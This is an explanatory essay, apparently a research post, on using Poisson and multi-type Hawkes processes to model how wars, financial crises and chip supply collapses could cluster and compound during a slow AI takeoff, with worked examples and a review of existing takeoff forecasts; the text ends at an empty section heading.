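# Self-exciting and clustered shocks: modelling compound disruptions during an AI takeoff

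## Shocks, shock rates and what AI takeoff models leave out

A war in East Asia could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced computer chips. The same war could set off a credit crisis, and AI companies would then lose their hardware and their funding within a few months of each other. Suppose a forecaster gives the war, the chip shortage and the credit crisis a 20% chance each over the coming decade. If the three events are independent, the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If half of all such wars would cause both of the other events, the chance is at least 10%. The forecast for the worst case therefore depends heavily on how the events are linked. Seismologists, insurers and financial economists have used several statistical models of such links for decades.

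A milder version of the case has already happened. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, examined how the war in Iran affected the supply of computing power. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz significantly raised electricity costs in much of Europe and Asia, where many chip factories and data centres operate. The United States avoided this increase because it produces more gas than it consumes and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not bid American gas up to the world price in the short run.

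Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from helping with a modest share of work to far exceeding humans. Forecasters measure it in different ways. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson counted the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. We assume throughout that takeoff lasts about ten years, which is on the slow side. Davidson at the time thought a shorter takeoff was about 80% likely, and one forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular AI forecasts, wrote in its August 2026 update that automated hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". The assumption matters because a slower takeoff is exposed to outside events for longer.

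A shock is a discrete event, such as a war, a financial crisis or a supply collapse, that can slow or stop AI development. A compound disruption occurs when the effects of two or more shocks, usually of different kinds, overlap in time. The shock rate, or intensity, is the expected number of shocks per year at a given moment, given what has happened so far. Most of the disagreement between models is about whether past events should change this rate.

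### The Poisson process

In the simplest model, a Poisson process, shocks arrive independently at a set rate, so one shock does not change the chance of another. At a rate of 0.2 a year, there is one shock every five years on average. Each of the 120 months in a decade then has about a 1 in 60 chance of containing a shock, and the chance that all of them pass without one is (59/60)^120, or 13.3%. Dividing the decade into ever shorter intervals brings this figure to e^(−0.2 × 10) = e^(−2), or 13.5%, which leaves an 86% chance of at least one shock in ten years.

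For any rate λ and any period of T years, the chance of exactly k shocks is

P(N = k) = e^(−λT) (λT)^k / k!

With λT = 2, that gives 27% for exactly one shock, 27% for exactly two and 32% for three or more.

Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that past shocks don't change the chance of another. At this rate, the chance of a shock in any given year is 18%, whether the year follows a world war or thirty years of peace. The rate can still change with the calendar, for example by rising towards a known dangerous date, and the process stays Poisson as long as earlier shocks don't alter the rate. Across many decades with the same rate, the variance of the number of shocks per decade should equal the average number, which here is 2. If the record mixes empty decades with decades of six or seven shocks, then either the shocks are not independent or the rate was not the same throughout.

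### Why shocks bunch

Three mechanisms could produce a record like that. First, one shock may trigger another, as when a war frightens lenders into calling in their loans. The Hawkes process models this by having each shock temporarily raise the rate of further shocks. Second, two shocks may share a cause. A blockade, for example, can stop chip shipments and crash the stock market in the same week, though neither event causes the other. Third, the background rate, which is the rate of shocks that no earlier shock triggered, may change over time, making some decades more dangerous than others.

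The right remedy depends on which one is at work. If the war triggers the credit crisis, a central bank may be able to prevent the crisis by lending quickly enough once the war starts. If a blockade causes the shortage and the crash together, there is no time to intervene between them. If the background rate of shocks is high, rescuing the banks after one war does not change the odds of the next.

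Bunching also changes the forecast when the average number of shocks stays the same. If shocks still average two a decade but come only in pairs, because one triggers the other or both share a cause, the pairs arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year. The chance of at least one shock in ten years then falls from 86% to 63%. A changing background rate has a similar effect. If half of all decades have a rate of 0.05 a year and the other half 0.35, the average is still 0.2, but the chance of at least one shock is 68%. So for a given average, bunching makes a takeoff with no shocks more likely and disrupted takeoffs worse.

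A changing background rate is easy to mistake for triggering. In the same example, suppose the forecaster doesn't know which sort of decade has just begun. A shock on the first day should raise the estimated rate from 0.2 to about 0.31 a year, because most shocks happen in dangerous decades. The shock is only evidence of the extra danger and didn't cause any of it. But triggering would leave the same observable pattern, with a higher chance of another shock after the first.

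Shocks can also cluster by chance, because independent shocks are not evenly spaced. At a rate of 0.2 a year, 18% of the gaps between shocks are shorter than a year, and 33% are shorter than two years. Two shocks in two years are therefore weak evidence for any of the mechanisms above. The evidence is weaker still when someone picked the period because it had a run of disasters, as tends to be the case when these discussions cite 1914 to 1920.

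### What the takeoff models contain

None of the main quantitative models of takeoff has a shock process in it, Poisson or otherwise.

Davidson's model uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms that use it. He estimated how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. His best guess was that this is 10,000 times as much as it would take to train AI that can do 20% of them. The model then simulates how quickly the world gets from the lower level to the higher one as spending on chips and research rises and AI takes over more of the research. Davidson gave several reasons why this might be slow. The chip supply chain is too complex to expand quickly, new researchers take years to become useful, hardware may be near its physical limits, and people may deliberately hold back. These factors all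 slow growth, but none is a sudden shock, such as a war that halves chip output in a month. A user who wanted to include such a shock would have to write it into the inputs by hand.

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, put a similar feedback loop inside a macroeconomic model for Epoch AI. An imaginary planner decides how much the world consumes, how much it invests and how much of the investment goes to AI. AI automates tasks, output grows, and the planner can spend more on AI. The stock of AI hardware, Q, changes according to

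dQ/dt = I_q H − δ_Q Q

where I_q is effective investment in hardware, H is how much computing power a unit of investment buys, and δ_Q is the rate at which hardware wears out. New machines come in and old ones wear out smoothly. A war that destroyed data centres would need another term, a sudden drop in Q, and the equation has no such term. Supply limits do enter, but as adjustment costs: the faster the planner expands the stock, the more each addition costs. That captures the difficulty of building quickly. It doesn't capture losing what someone has already built.

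In the basic version of GATE, the planner also has perfect foresight. An optional add-on introduces uncertainty, but only about what share of tasks a given amount of computing power can automate. In their limitations section, Erdil and colleagues discuss training data, labour markets, competition between AI companies and regulation, among other things, but not wars or financial crises. The closest they come is in their plans for future work, where they suggest adding electricity supply and chip manufacturing capacity as constraints on growth. In its guide to the online version, Epoch AI tells users to treat the results as conditional forecasts rather than as Epoch's own predictions. One condition is that AI improves solely through more computing power and better algorithms.

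The AI Futures Model is the most actively maintained of the three. It forecasts dates for a series of milestones, starting with the Automated Coder, an AI that codes so well that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires by extrapolating three trends separately: the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up that AI gives to engineers, and AI companies' revenue. The model then simulates how quickly research reaches the Automated Coder and later milestones, with AI doing a growing share of the work.

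In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. All the reasons he gave concerned AI progress itself, such as newly tested models and a faster trend in task length. The AI Futures Project's August update then clarified what the dates mean. Earlier documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the project conceded that the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this" and that some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. The forecasts are now conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible.

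The forecasters still adjust the model's output by hand. One of them lowered his estimate of the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, partly to allow for "unknown unknowns". That cut doesn't cover wars or crashes, because the new condition rules them out.

The group considers such events plausible and includes them in its tabletop exercises, but leaves them out of its quantitative modelling. AI 2027, the scenario it published in 2025, describes these exercises, in which players act out the arrival of advanced AI. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games end in a third world war.

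Leaving them out is a defensible way to build a model, provided somebody supplies the missing part. The step from a known loss of computing power to a delay in AI is more tractable than it may look. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses two equations for it, which in slightly altered notation are

Y = F(A × C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^θ

Y is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, C is training compute, A is a multiplier for the quality of algorithms, and E is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and θ sets how much extra experiments help. A chip shortage that reduces both uses of computing power slows progress immediately by lowering C. It also lowers E, so A grows more slowly. Even after the chip supply recovers, A remains lower than it would have been without the shortage. A model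 of shocks is supposed to provide the size and timing of the loss, which the equations take as inputs.

### Odds on an invasion of Taiwan

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post from early 2026, accepts that a forecasting model can reasonably ignore outside shocks, but argues that forecasters should say clearly when they do this and give the odds of such shocks if they are significant. The post also objects that AI forecasts, when they include a conflict with China at all, mostly assume it would be about AI. In the original AI 2027 scenario, for example, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only in response to the American lead in computing power. But China has been building invasion barges and rehearsing landings for reasons that have little to do with AI, and a war could come before either government takes advanced AI seriously.

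The August update meets the first of those requests and not the second. The AI Futures Project considers a conditional forecast more informative than an attempt to weigh up various levels of slowdown. That seems fair for a group whose expertise is in AI progress, but anyone who plans around the dates needs the other half too. (Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did multiply odds of derailment by war and depression into a forecast in 2023, so it is possible to try.)

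For Taiwan, at least, prediction markets provide starting estimates. The post quotes probabilities from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, of around 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and around 37% for one before 2030. Its author thought the 22% was perhaps a bit high and had bet in that market. The author also doubted that these markets count blockades and other actions short of invasion, and noted that the chance of a more limited conflict was higher on other markets.

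Counting from the start of 2026, the traders' prices of a 22% chance over two years and a 37% chance over four years both convert to a rate of 0.12 a year. (Counting from a few months later makes the two-year rate slightly higher.) The two prices look much like a Poisson process with a steady rate. The traders did not price in a large spike for 2027, the Chinese army's centenary, which people often name as the year by which it wants to be ready for a war over Taiwan.

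Prices like these also go out of date predictably. At a steady rate of 0.12 a year, twelve months without an invasion would lower the first figure to about 11% and the second to about 30%, even if nobody changed their mind about China. The 22% would therefore be too high to use at the end of 2026.

The same rate gives a 70% chance of an invasion over a ten-year takeoff, compared with 21% over two years. The ten-year figure is probably too high. One reason to worry about the late 2020s is that China's leaders may believe their opportunity will shrink as growth slows and the population ages. If so, the rate should fall afterwards. The post also concedes that the argument matters less to people who are confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030.

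A prediction market on an invasion gives no information about whether a credit crisis would follow. Multiplying its price by the odds of a credit crisis in an ordinary decade assumes that an invasion wouldn't change those odds, which repeats the mistake that produced the 0.8%.

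## The Hawkes process: how one shock raises the rate of the next

The Hawkes process lets a forecaster assume that an invasion raises the odds of another shock. Hawkes introduced the model in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes* (1971) and suggested using it for epidemics, computer failures and firing neurons. Seismologists adopted it in the late 1970s, and much of its current popularity probably comes from finance. The basic version has only one kind of shock, so a war and a credit crisis count as the same thing. Versions with several kinds are built from the same parts.

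### The rate formula

The shock rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − t_i), summed over all shocks with t_i < t

Here λ(t) is the shock rate in shocks per year, and μ is the background rate. The dates of past shocks are t_1, t_2 and so on, so t − t_i is the time since shock number i. The function g, called the kernel, gives the amount that a shock adds to the rate at each moment after it happens. Contributions from different shocks add up. If g is zero everywhere, the model reduces to a Poisson process with rate μ.

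The most common kernel is exponential:

g(s) = α e^(−βs)

Each shock immediately raises the rate by α, and the increase then fades at a speed set by β. As an illustration, suppose the background rate is 0.1 a year, α is 0.5 a year and β is 1 per year. The increase then halves about every eight months. If shocks happen 2, 3 and 3.5 years after the start, the rate moves as follows.

| Years from start | Event | Rate just before | Rate just after |
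|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | First shock | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3.0 | Second shock | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 3.5 | Third shock | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 5.5 | None | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 8.5 | None | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Just before the third shock, the rate of 0.51 is made up of 0.10 from the background, 0.11 left over from the first shock and 0.30 from the second. The third shock adds 0.50, which raises the rate to about ten times its background level. After five years without another shock, the rate is almost back to that level.

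With an exponential kernel, the contributions of all past shocks fade by the same factor, so the forecaster only needs to track the current excess over the background rate. This excess is multiplied by e^(−β × time elapsed) between shocks and rises by α at each shock. Two histories that lead to the same rate today therefore give the same odds for the future. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, give this property as the reason the exponential kernel became the default.

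The example also assumes that no earlier shock is still raising the rate when the period begins. This can be exactly true for kernels that fall to zero after a fixed time. If a shock's effect ends completely after five years, for example, then five years without a shock return the process to the state it would have had with no history, as *Renewal in Hawkes processes with self-excitation and inhibition* (2018) explains. An exponential kernel never reaches zero, but five years after a shock in the example, only 0.003 of the original 0.5 is left.

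### The branching ratio

The branching ratio n is the average number of further shocks that one shock triggers directly. It follows from the kernel. During a short interval of length ds, when a shock is s years old, the shock adds g(s) ds to the expected number of new shocks. Adding this up over all ages gives the area under the kernel:

n = ∫ g(s) ds from 0 to ∞ = α/β for the exponential kernel

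In the example, the branching ratio n is 0.5/1 = 0.5. A kernel with α = 5 and β = 10 has the same ratio, but its effect starts ten times as strong and is nearly gone after six months. The branching ratio measures how much triggering occurs, and the kernel's shape determines when it occurs.

The number of shocks that one shock triggers directly has a Poisson distribution with mean n. At n = 0.5, 61% of shocks trigger nothing, 30% trigger exactly one other shock, and 9% trigger two or more.

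### Clusters

Hawkes and Oakes (1974), in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process*, showed that the same process can also be described as a collection of family trees. Background shocks arrive as a Poisson process with rate μ. Each one produces direct offspring at rate g(s) when it is s years old, the offspring produce their own offspring in the same way, and so on until a generation produces none. A cluster is a background shock together with all its descendants.

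The two descriptions agree because the rates of independent Poisson streams add. At time t, background shocks arrive at rate μ, and each past shock produces offspring at rate g(t − t_i). Adding these rates gives the rate formula.

Family trees make the averages easy to find. A background shock has n children on average, n² grandchildren, n³ great-grandchildren and so on. The mean cluster size, counting the background shock itself, is

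1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

provided that n is below 1. Since clusters begin at rate μ, the long-run mean rate of shocks is μ/(1 − n). In the example the mean cluster has two shocks, and the mean rate is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2 a year. That is the same average as in the earlier Poisson example, but half of these shocks come from other shocks. In general, n is also the share of all shocks that some earlier shock triggered.

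After a quiet start, the mean rate takes time to reach its long-run value. In the example, it rises from 0.1 a year to 0.14 after one year and 0.19 after five. Using the long-run mean from the first day would slightly overstate the number of shocks in the decade.

### How triggering spreads out the counts

Triggering raises the variance of the number of shocks per period above the mean, and the cluster picture shows by how much.

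Let S be the number of shocks in a cluster. Over a long period of T years, the number of clusters has a Poisson distribution with mean μT, and nearly all clusters that begin in the period also end in it. The total number of shocks is then a sum of independent cluster sizes, with mean μT × E[S] and variance μT × E[S²], where E stands for the average. The ratio of variance to mean is therefore E[S²]/E[S].

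To find E[S²], split a cluster into the background shock and the smaller clusters that its direct offspring begin. Each of those has the same distribution as the whole, and their number is Poisson with mean n. The rule for the variance of such a sum therefore applies again, and Var(S) = n E[S²]. But E[S²] is also Var(S) plus the square of the mean, so

E[S²] = n E[S²] + 1/(1 − n)²

which gives E[S²] = 1/(1 − n)³. Dividing by the mean cluster size leaves a long-run variance-to-mean ratio of

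1/(1 − n)²

At n = 0.5 the ratio is 4. It is lower over shorter periods, because the boundaries between periods split some clusters. A covariance formula in Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015), *Hawkes Processes*, implies a ratio of 1.6 for yearly counts in the example and 3.4 for counts by decade.

The unevenness of the record is not enough to infer the branching ratio. Hawkes warned against a version of this inference in the original paper. For the exponential kernel, Hawkes constructed a process with no triggering. Its rate drifts at random for outside reasons, yet it has exactly the same covariances as the self-exciting process. No amount of data on means, variances and correlations could distinguish the two. A ratio of 4 is therefore equally compatible with a branching ratio of 0.5 and with some decades being more dangerous than others.

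### How large clusters get

A mean of two shocks per cluster doesn't imply that the typical cluster is a pair. The chance that a cluster contains exactly k shocks follows the Borel distribution:

P(S = k) = e^(−nk) (nk)^(k−1) / k!

The first few values are easy to check by hand. At n = 0.5, the background shock has a 61% chance of triggering nothing, which leaves a cluster of one. A pair forms if the background shock triggers exactly one other (30%) and that one triggers nothing (61%), which has an 18% chance. A triple forms either as a chain, in which each shock triggers the next (5.6%), or when the background shock triggers both of the others directly (2.8%), for a total of about 8%.

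| Branching ratio | Single shock | Pair | Triple | Four or more | Mean size | Long-run variance-to-mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 13% | 3% | 1% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 18% | 8% | 13% | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 16% | 9% | 30% | 5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 15% | 8% | 36% | 10 | 100 |

Most clusters at n = 0.5 are single shocks, but these make up only 30% of all shocks because the larger clusters contain so many. About 1% of clusters have more than ten shocks.

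The kernel's shape doesn't affect any of these figures, because cluster size depends on the kernel only through the branching ratio n (Daw, 2022, *Conditional Uniformity and Hawkes Processes*). Cluster duration is harder to derive, but Daw does so for the exponential kernel. With β = 1, the average time from the first shock to the last is one year in a pair and 1.8 years in a triple. For a given n, duration is proportional to 1/β, so the same clusters would last twice as long if the effects faded half as fast.

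Compound disruption requires the effects of shocks to overlap, so it depends on the decay rate β. Suppose each shock disrupts chip supply for a year. If β is 1 per year, the effects of two shocks from the same cluster will often overlap. If β is 0.1, the average gap between a shock and one it triggers is ten years, and the industry will usually have recovered before the next shock arrives.

### When the branching ratio approaches or passes 1

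As n rises towards 1, the mean cluster size grows without limit, but small clusters remain common. Between n = 0.5 and n = 0.9, the mean rises fivefold, while the share of single shocks falls only from 61% to 41%. Nearly all of the increase comes from rare, very large clusters, and a short record could easily contain none of them.

When n = 1, every cluster still ends, but the mean cluster size is infinite. A cluster has a 37% chance of containing only one shock and about an 8% chance of containing a hundred or more.

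When the branching ratio n is above 1, some clusters never end. At n = 1.2, a given background shock has a 31% chance of starting an endless chain. The expected rate then grows exponentially, and with β = 1 it would eventually double about every three and a half years. No real chain of wars and financial crises can continue like this, if only because there are a limited number of banks to fail and countries to be drawn into war. But n has to be below 1 only in the long run. It could be above 1 during a bad decade, provided that something brings it down later. The long-run formulas would not apply to that decade, so the forecaster would have to simulate it directly.

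### Simulation by thinning

The standard way to simulate a Hawkes process is thinning, which the seismologist Yosihiko Ogata adapted for this purpose in 1981. Thinning generates candidate shocks too often, then discards the right proportion of them. Laub and colleagues describe the procedure as follows in their 2015 survey.

1. Start at time zero and calculate the current rate. Call it M. Between shocks the rate can only fall, so M is a ceiling until the next shock.
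2. Draw a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with mean 1/M, and move forward by that amount. If this goes past the end of the period, stop.
3. Calculate the true rate λ(t) at the new time. Keep the candidate as a real shock with probability λ(t)/M, and otherwise discard it.
4. If the candidate was kept, add it to the history, which raises the rate. In either case, calculate a new ceiling M and return to step 2.

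Just after the third shock in the table, M is 1.01. If the random draw gives a wait of 0.8 years, the true rate will have fallen to 0.51 by then, so the candidate has about a 50% chance of becoming the fourth shock. Repeating the procedure many thousands of times gives the chance of any outcome, such as three shocks within two years.

The ceiling in step 1 fails if a shock's effect builds up before it fades. For example, a debt crisis might bring down a government only after a year or two of austerity. The simulation then needs a higher ceiling, such as one based on the kernel's peak.

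Another method, based on the cluster picture, is to generate the background shocks and then add their descendants one generation at a time. Published code for this is worth checking to make sure it continues past the first generation. Laub and colleagues report in their 2024 review that their own earlier algorithm stopped at the direct offspring of background shocks, and that the mistake was repeated in their textbook and in *Fifty years later* (Worrall, Browning and colleagues, 2022). The faulty version produces an average of 1.5 shocks per cluster instead of 2 at n = 0.5, and 1.9 instead of 10 at n = 0.9.

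### Effects that fade slowly

The main alternative to the exponential kernel is a power law, which seismologists use for aftershocks:

g(s) = K / (s + c)^p, with p > 1 and n = K c^(1−p) / (p − 1)

An exponential kernel loses the same fraction of its strength every year, while a power law fades quickly at first and then more and more slowly. To compare them, we can set n = 0.5 and p = 2 and choose c so that half of all direct offspring arrive within about eight months, as in the exponential example. The power law then gives a higher rate than the exponential for the first three months, a lower one until nearly the end of the third year, and a higher one after that. Under the power law, 6.5% of a shock's direct offspring arrive more than ten years after it, compared with less than 0.01% under the exponential kernel.

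Cluster sizes are the same in both models, so over centuries they produce equally many shocks, but over ten years they differ. Under the power law, some of the shocks that a war in the first year triggers will arrive after the takeoff has ended. Wars and crises from before the takeoff may also still be raising the rate when the takeoff begins, which makes it harder to justify assuming a quiet start.

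Worrall and colleagues note that in almost all realistic applications it is not obvious which kernel is appropriate. Researchers often choose the exponential kernel because it makes calculations fast. That is a good reason when the data are millions of stock trades, but not when they are a few wars and depressions, because twenty shocks have only 190 pairs and a laptop can handle any kernel. Forecasters of rare shocks should try the exponential kernel and an alternative, and report whether the answer changes.

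### Shocks of unequal strength

In the basic model every shock triggers n others on average, whether it is a world war or a border skirmish. A more realistic version gives each shock a size, which statisticians call a mark:

λ(t) = μ + Σ η(m_i) ν(t − t_i)

Here m_i is the size of shock i, η(m_i) is the average number of shocks that a shock of that size triggers directly, and ν describes how those shocks are spread over time. The branching ratio is now the average of η over shocks of all sizes.

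Suppose that 90% of shocks are minor and trigger 0.2 others on average, while the remaining 10% are major and trigger 3.2. The branching ratio is still 0.5 and the mean cluster still has two shocks. But 74% of clusters now contain only one shock, up from 61%, and the long-run variance-to-mean ratio rises from 4 to about 7. A forecaster who saw that ratio and assumed all shocks were alike would estimate the branching ratio at 0.63 instead of 0.5.

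The difference is largest just after a shock, when its size is known. A minor shock leads to 0.4 further shocks on average, counting all generations, and a major one leads to 6.4, so an average branching ratio is of little help in forecasting what will follow a major war that has just begun.

The pattern doesn't depend on having two distinct classes of shock. *Delayed Hawkes birth-death processes* (2023) gives cluster sizes for shocks whose strength varies continuously. If strengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5, 67% of clusters are single shocks and the variance-to-mean ratio is 5.

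Strengths could also vary much more than this, following a heavy-tailed power law in which a few shocks trigger far more others than the rest do. In the basic model with n = 0.5, a large cluster builds up over many generations, and its probability falls by more than a sixth with each additional shock. With heavy tails, the probability falls much more slowly, and the most likely cause of a huge cluster is one shock with an exceptional number of direct offspring. A cluster of 100 would typically contain one shock that triggered about 50 others, each of which started a small cluster averaging two shocks, including itself.

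Mathematicians call this the principle of a single big jump. *Tail Asymptotics of Cluster Sizes in Multivariate Heavy-Tailed Hawkes Processes* (Blanchet, Laeven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the principle is incomplete when there are several kinds of shock, because some extreme outcomes are most likely to come from two or more exceptional shocks. The paper also gives a method for finding the most likely combination. A companion paper by the same group, *Sample Path Large Deviations for Multivariate Heavy-Tailed Hawkes Processes* (2025), proves that the probabilities of the most extreme outcomes are essentially the same as if every shock in a cluster happened at the same moment as the first.

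These theorems describe the limit in which the period and the number of shocks both grow indefinitely. A decade with a handful of shocks is far from that limit, and a three-year delay within a cluster takes up a large part of a ten-year takeoff. The results are more useful for deciding which risks to prioritize. If triggering is heavy-tailed, the worst decades mostly come from one or two exceptional shocks, so a planner should put more effort into preparing for those than for long chains of moderate ones.

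### Shocks that make others less likely

Some shocks probably reduce the risk of others for a while. A war can leave both sides too exhausted to fight again, and a banking crisis can lead to stricter rules for banks. A negative kernel represents this, but the sum in the rate formula could then fall below zero, which makes no sense for a rate. The usual solution is to replace any negative value with zero:

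λ(t) = max(μ + Σ g(t − t_i), 0)

With a background rate of 0.2 a year, a shock might lower the rate by 0.2 at first, with the effect decaying at a rate of β = 0.2 a year. The rate then drops to zero and climbs back to 0.13 over the next five years. Shocks under this model are more evenly spaced than in a Poisson process, so the variance of the number of shocks is smaller than the mean.

The cluster picture does not apply here because a shock cannot have a negative number of offspring, and the formulas based on 1 − n do not apply either. Thinning still works. A kernel can also be positive at first and negative later, for example when a crisis spreads for a year and then produces reforms that last for ten. The two effects may partly cancel in counts by decade, so a record that looks like a Poisson process could still contain a lot of triggering.

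### Background shocks with a rhythm of their own

The last assumption to relax is that background shocks arrive as a Poisson process. This may not hold if, for example, great powers need a generation to rearm after a war, or investors need a decade to forget a crash. In a renewal Hawkes process, which Wheatley and colleagues introduced in 2016, the background rate depends on the time since the last background shock, while triggering works as before.

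Suppose that background shocks are still ten years apart on average, but the gaps are more regular than in a Poisson process. If the gaps follow a gamma distribution with shape 2, a common choice, the background rate is 0.03 a year one year after a background shock, 0.13 after ten years and 0.17 after thirty. The risk at the start of a takeoff then rises with the time since the last background shock.

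Cui, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Renewal Hawkes Processes*, added three versions in which outside events can reset the clock. In the first, only outside events reset it. In the second, it resets at an outside event or a background shock, whichever comes first, and in the third, whichever comes later. They derived equations for the expected number of shocks and used them to decide when to replace parts in machines whose failures cascade. In a model of wars, the equivalent of replacing a part might be a peace treaty or a change of leadership.

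Regular background shocks also make triggering look weaker than it is. With the gamma distribution above and a true branching ratio of 0.5, the long-run variance-to-mean ratio is 3, compared with 4 for a Poisson background. A forecaster who assumed a Poisson background would therefore estimate the branching ratio at 0.42. In the renewal model, only a background shock restarts the waiting time. To use the model correctly, a forecaster has to know which past shocks were background shocks, and historians still disagree about this for most wars and financial crises.

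## Several kinds of shock that trigger one another

A war is far more likely to cut off the supply of chips than a chip shortage is to start a war. The basic Hawkes process cannot represent this difference, but Hawkes's 1971 paper also includes a version with several kinds of shock. Each kind has its own rate, and a shock of one kind can raise the rate of every other kind by a different amount.

### The branching matrix

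The rate of shocks of kind i at time t is

λ_i(t) = μ_i + Σ_j Σ_k g_ij(t − t_jk), summed over all kinds j and all past shocks k of each kind

Here μ_i is the background rate of kind i, and t_jk is the date of the kth shock of kind j. The kernel g_ij is how much a shock of kind j adds to the rate of kind i at each later moment. Three kinds of shock need nine kernels, which can act at different speeds. A war might stop shipping within days, while a depression might take years to bring a warlike government to power.

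The area under each kernel is a branching ratio. The branching matrix G collects these ratios in a table:

G_ij = ∫ g_ij(s) ds from 0 to ∞ = average number of shocks of kind i that one shock of kind j triggers directly

*Simulation and Calibration of a Fully Bayesian Marked Multidimensional Hawkes Process* (2018) covers exponential kernels in which each pair of kinds of shock has its own initial jump and decay rate.

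The family trees also carry over. A war can have wars, crises and supply collapses among its direct offspring, in independent Poisson numbers, and each of those has offspring according to its own column of G. The entries of G² are the average numbers of grandchildren, those of G³ the great-grandchildren, and so on. Adding up all generations, including the original shock, gives

I + G + G² + G³ + … = (I − G)^(−1)

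where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The long-run mean rates m follow from the same logic. Every shock is either a background shock or the direct offspring of another shock, so m = μ + Gm, and therefore

m = (I − G)^(−1) μ

This is the counterpart of μ/(1 − n) for one kind of shock.

### When the chains die out

The sum over generations is finite only if the spectral radius of G, the largest absolute value of any of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius is usually the factor by which the expected number of shocks changes from one generation to the next, once the chain has run long enough for the mix of kinds to settle. According to *Non-normal amplification in multitype Hawkes-ETAS models of earthquake triggering* (2026), clusters are finite on average if the spectral radius is below 1, there is no steady long-run rate if it is above 1,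 and a value of exactly 1 needs separate treatment.

Looking at the entries of G one at a time can make shocks seem more or less likely to keep triggering one another than they are. Suppose every war triggers five supply collapses on average, but nothing triggers wars and supply collapses trigger nothing. The spectral radius is then zero, because every chain stops after one generation. Now suppose there are three kinds of shock, and each shock triggers an average of 0.4 shocks of every kind, including its own. No entry is close to 1, but each shock triggers 1.2 others on average, so some clusters never end. Large entries are dangerous mainly when they form a loop that leads back to the kind of shock that started it.

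### War, financial crisis and supply collapse

The numbers in the following example are invented. They are meant to show how the calculation works, not to estimate anything.

| Kind of shock | Background rate per year | Triggered by one war | Triggered by one crisis | Triggered by one collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Financial crisis | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
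| Supply collapse | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A war directly triggers 1.0 other shocks on average, but most of these are crises and collapses, which trigger far fewer shocks themselves. The mean cluster size is therefore finite, whereas with only one kind of shock, an average of 1.0 would make it infinite. Starting from one war, the expected number of shocks is 1.00 in the first generation, 0.40 in the second, 0.17 in the third and 0.07 in the fourth. The ratio between successive generations settles at about 0.42, which is the spectral radius.

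The entries of (I − G)^(−1) count everything that follows from a shock, plus the shock itself:

| Average number in the cluster | Starting with a war | Starting with a crisis | Starting with a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | 1.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Financial crises | 0.61 | 1.35 | 0.24 |
| Supply collapses | 0.91 | 0.35 | 1.19 |
| All shocks | 2.68 | 1.78 | 1.47 |

We get the long-run rate of crises by multiplying the entries in the second row by the background rates of wars, crises and collapses and adding the results: 0.61 × 0.03 + 1.35 × 0.04 + 0.24 × 0.05, or about 0.084 a year. The same calculation gives about 0.040 wars and 0.101 supply collapses a year. Earlier shocks trigger only a quarter of the wars, compared with about half of the crises and collapses.

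It is easy to mix up rows and columns in this calculation. Each column of the matrix G represents a triggering shock, but Laub and colleagues use rows for the triggering shocks. Using their layout with the formula above would give 0.105 wars a year, more than twice the right answer. Checking the spectral radius would not reveal the mistake, because it is the same for both layouts.

About half of the crises that a war causes are indirect. A war triggers 0.30 crises directly, on average, but leads to 0.61 in total. Of the difference, 0.09 comes from supply collapses that the war triggers, which then trigger crises (0.6 × 0.15). Another 0.06 comes from crises that trigger further crises, 0.03 from further wars that trigger crises, and the rest from longer chains of shocks.

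Wars lead to the most further shocks, an average of 1.68 each, compared with 0.78 for a crisis and 0.47 for a supply collapse. Wars make up a quarter of the background shocks, but 48% of all triggered shocks descend from them. These figures weight all shocks equally. The row for supply collapses is more relevant to a planner concerned mainly with the chip supply, and there too a war is the worst starting point by a wide margin.

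The table also shows how much weakening one link would help. If stockpiles of chips and materials halved the number of supply collapses per war, from 0.6 to 0.3, a war would lead to 1.18 further shocks instead of 1.68. Most of that reduction is in supply collapses, but about 0.08 is in financial crises, which the stockpiles don't directly prevent.

For compound disruption, the important quantity is the chance that a war brings both a crisis and a collapse. The chance that it triggers at least one of each directly is

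(1 − e^(−0.3)) × (1 − e^(−0.6)) = 0.26 × 0.45 = 12%

Counting all the shocks that descend from the war, directly or indirectly, doubles this figure. The chance that no crisis follows is 65.0%, the chance that no collapse follows is 48.5%, and the chance that neither follows is 38.2%. The chance of at least one of each is therefore 1 − 0.650 − 0.485 + 0.382, or about 25%. Whether they overlap in time, or even fall within the same takeoff, depends on the kernels.

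### Effects that need additions to the model

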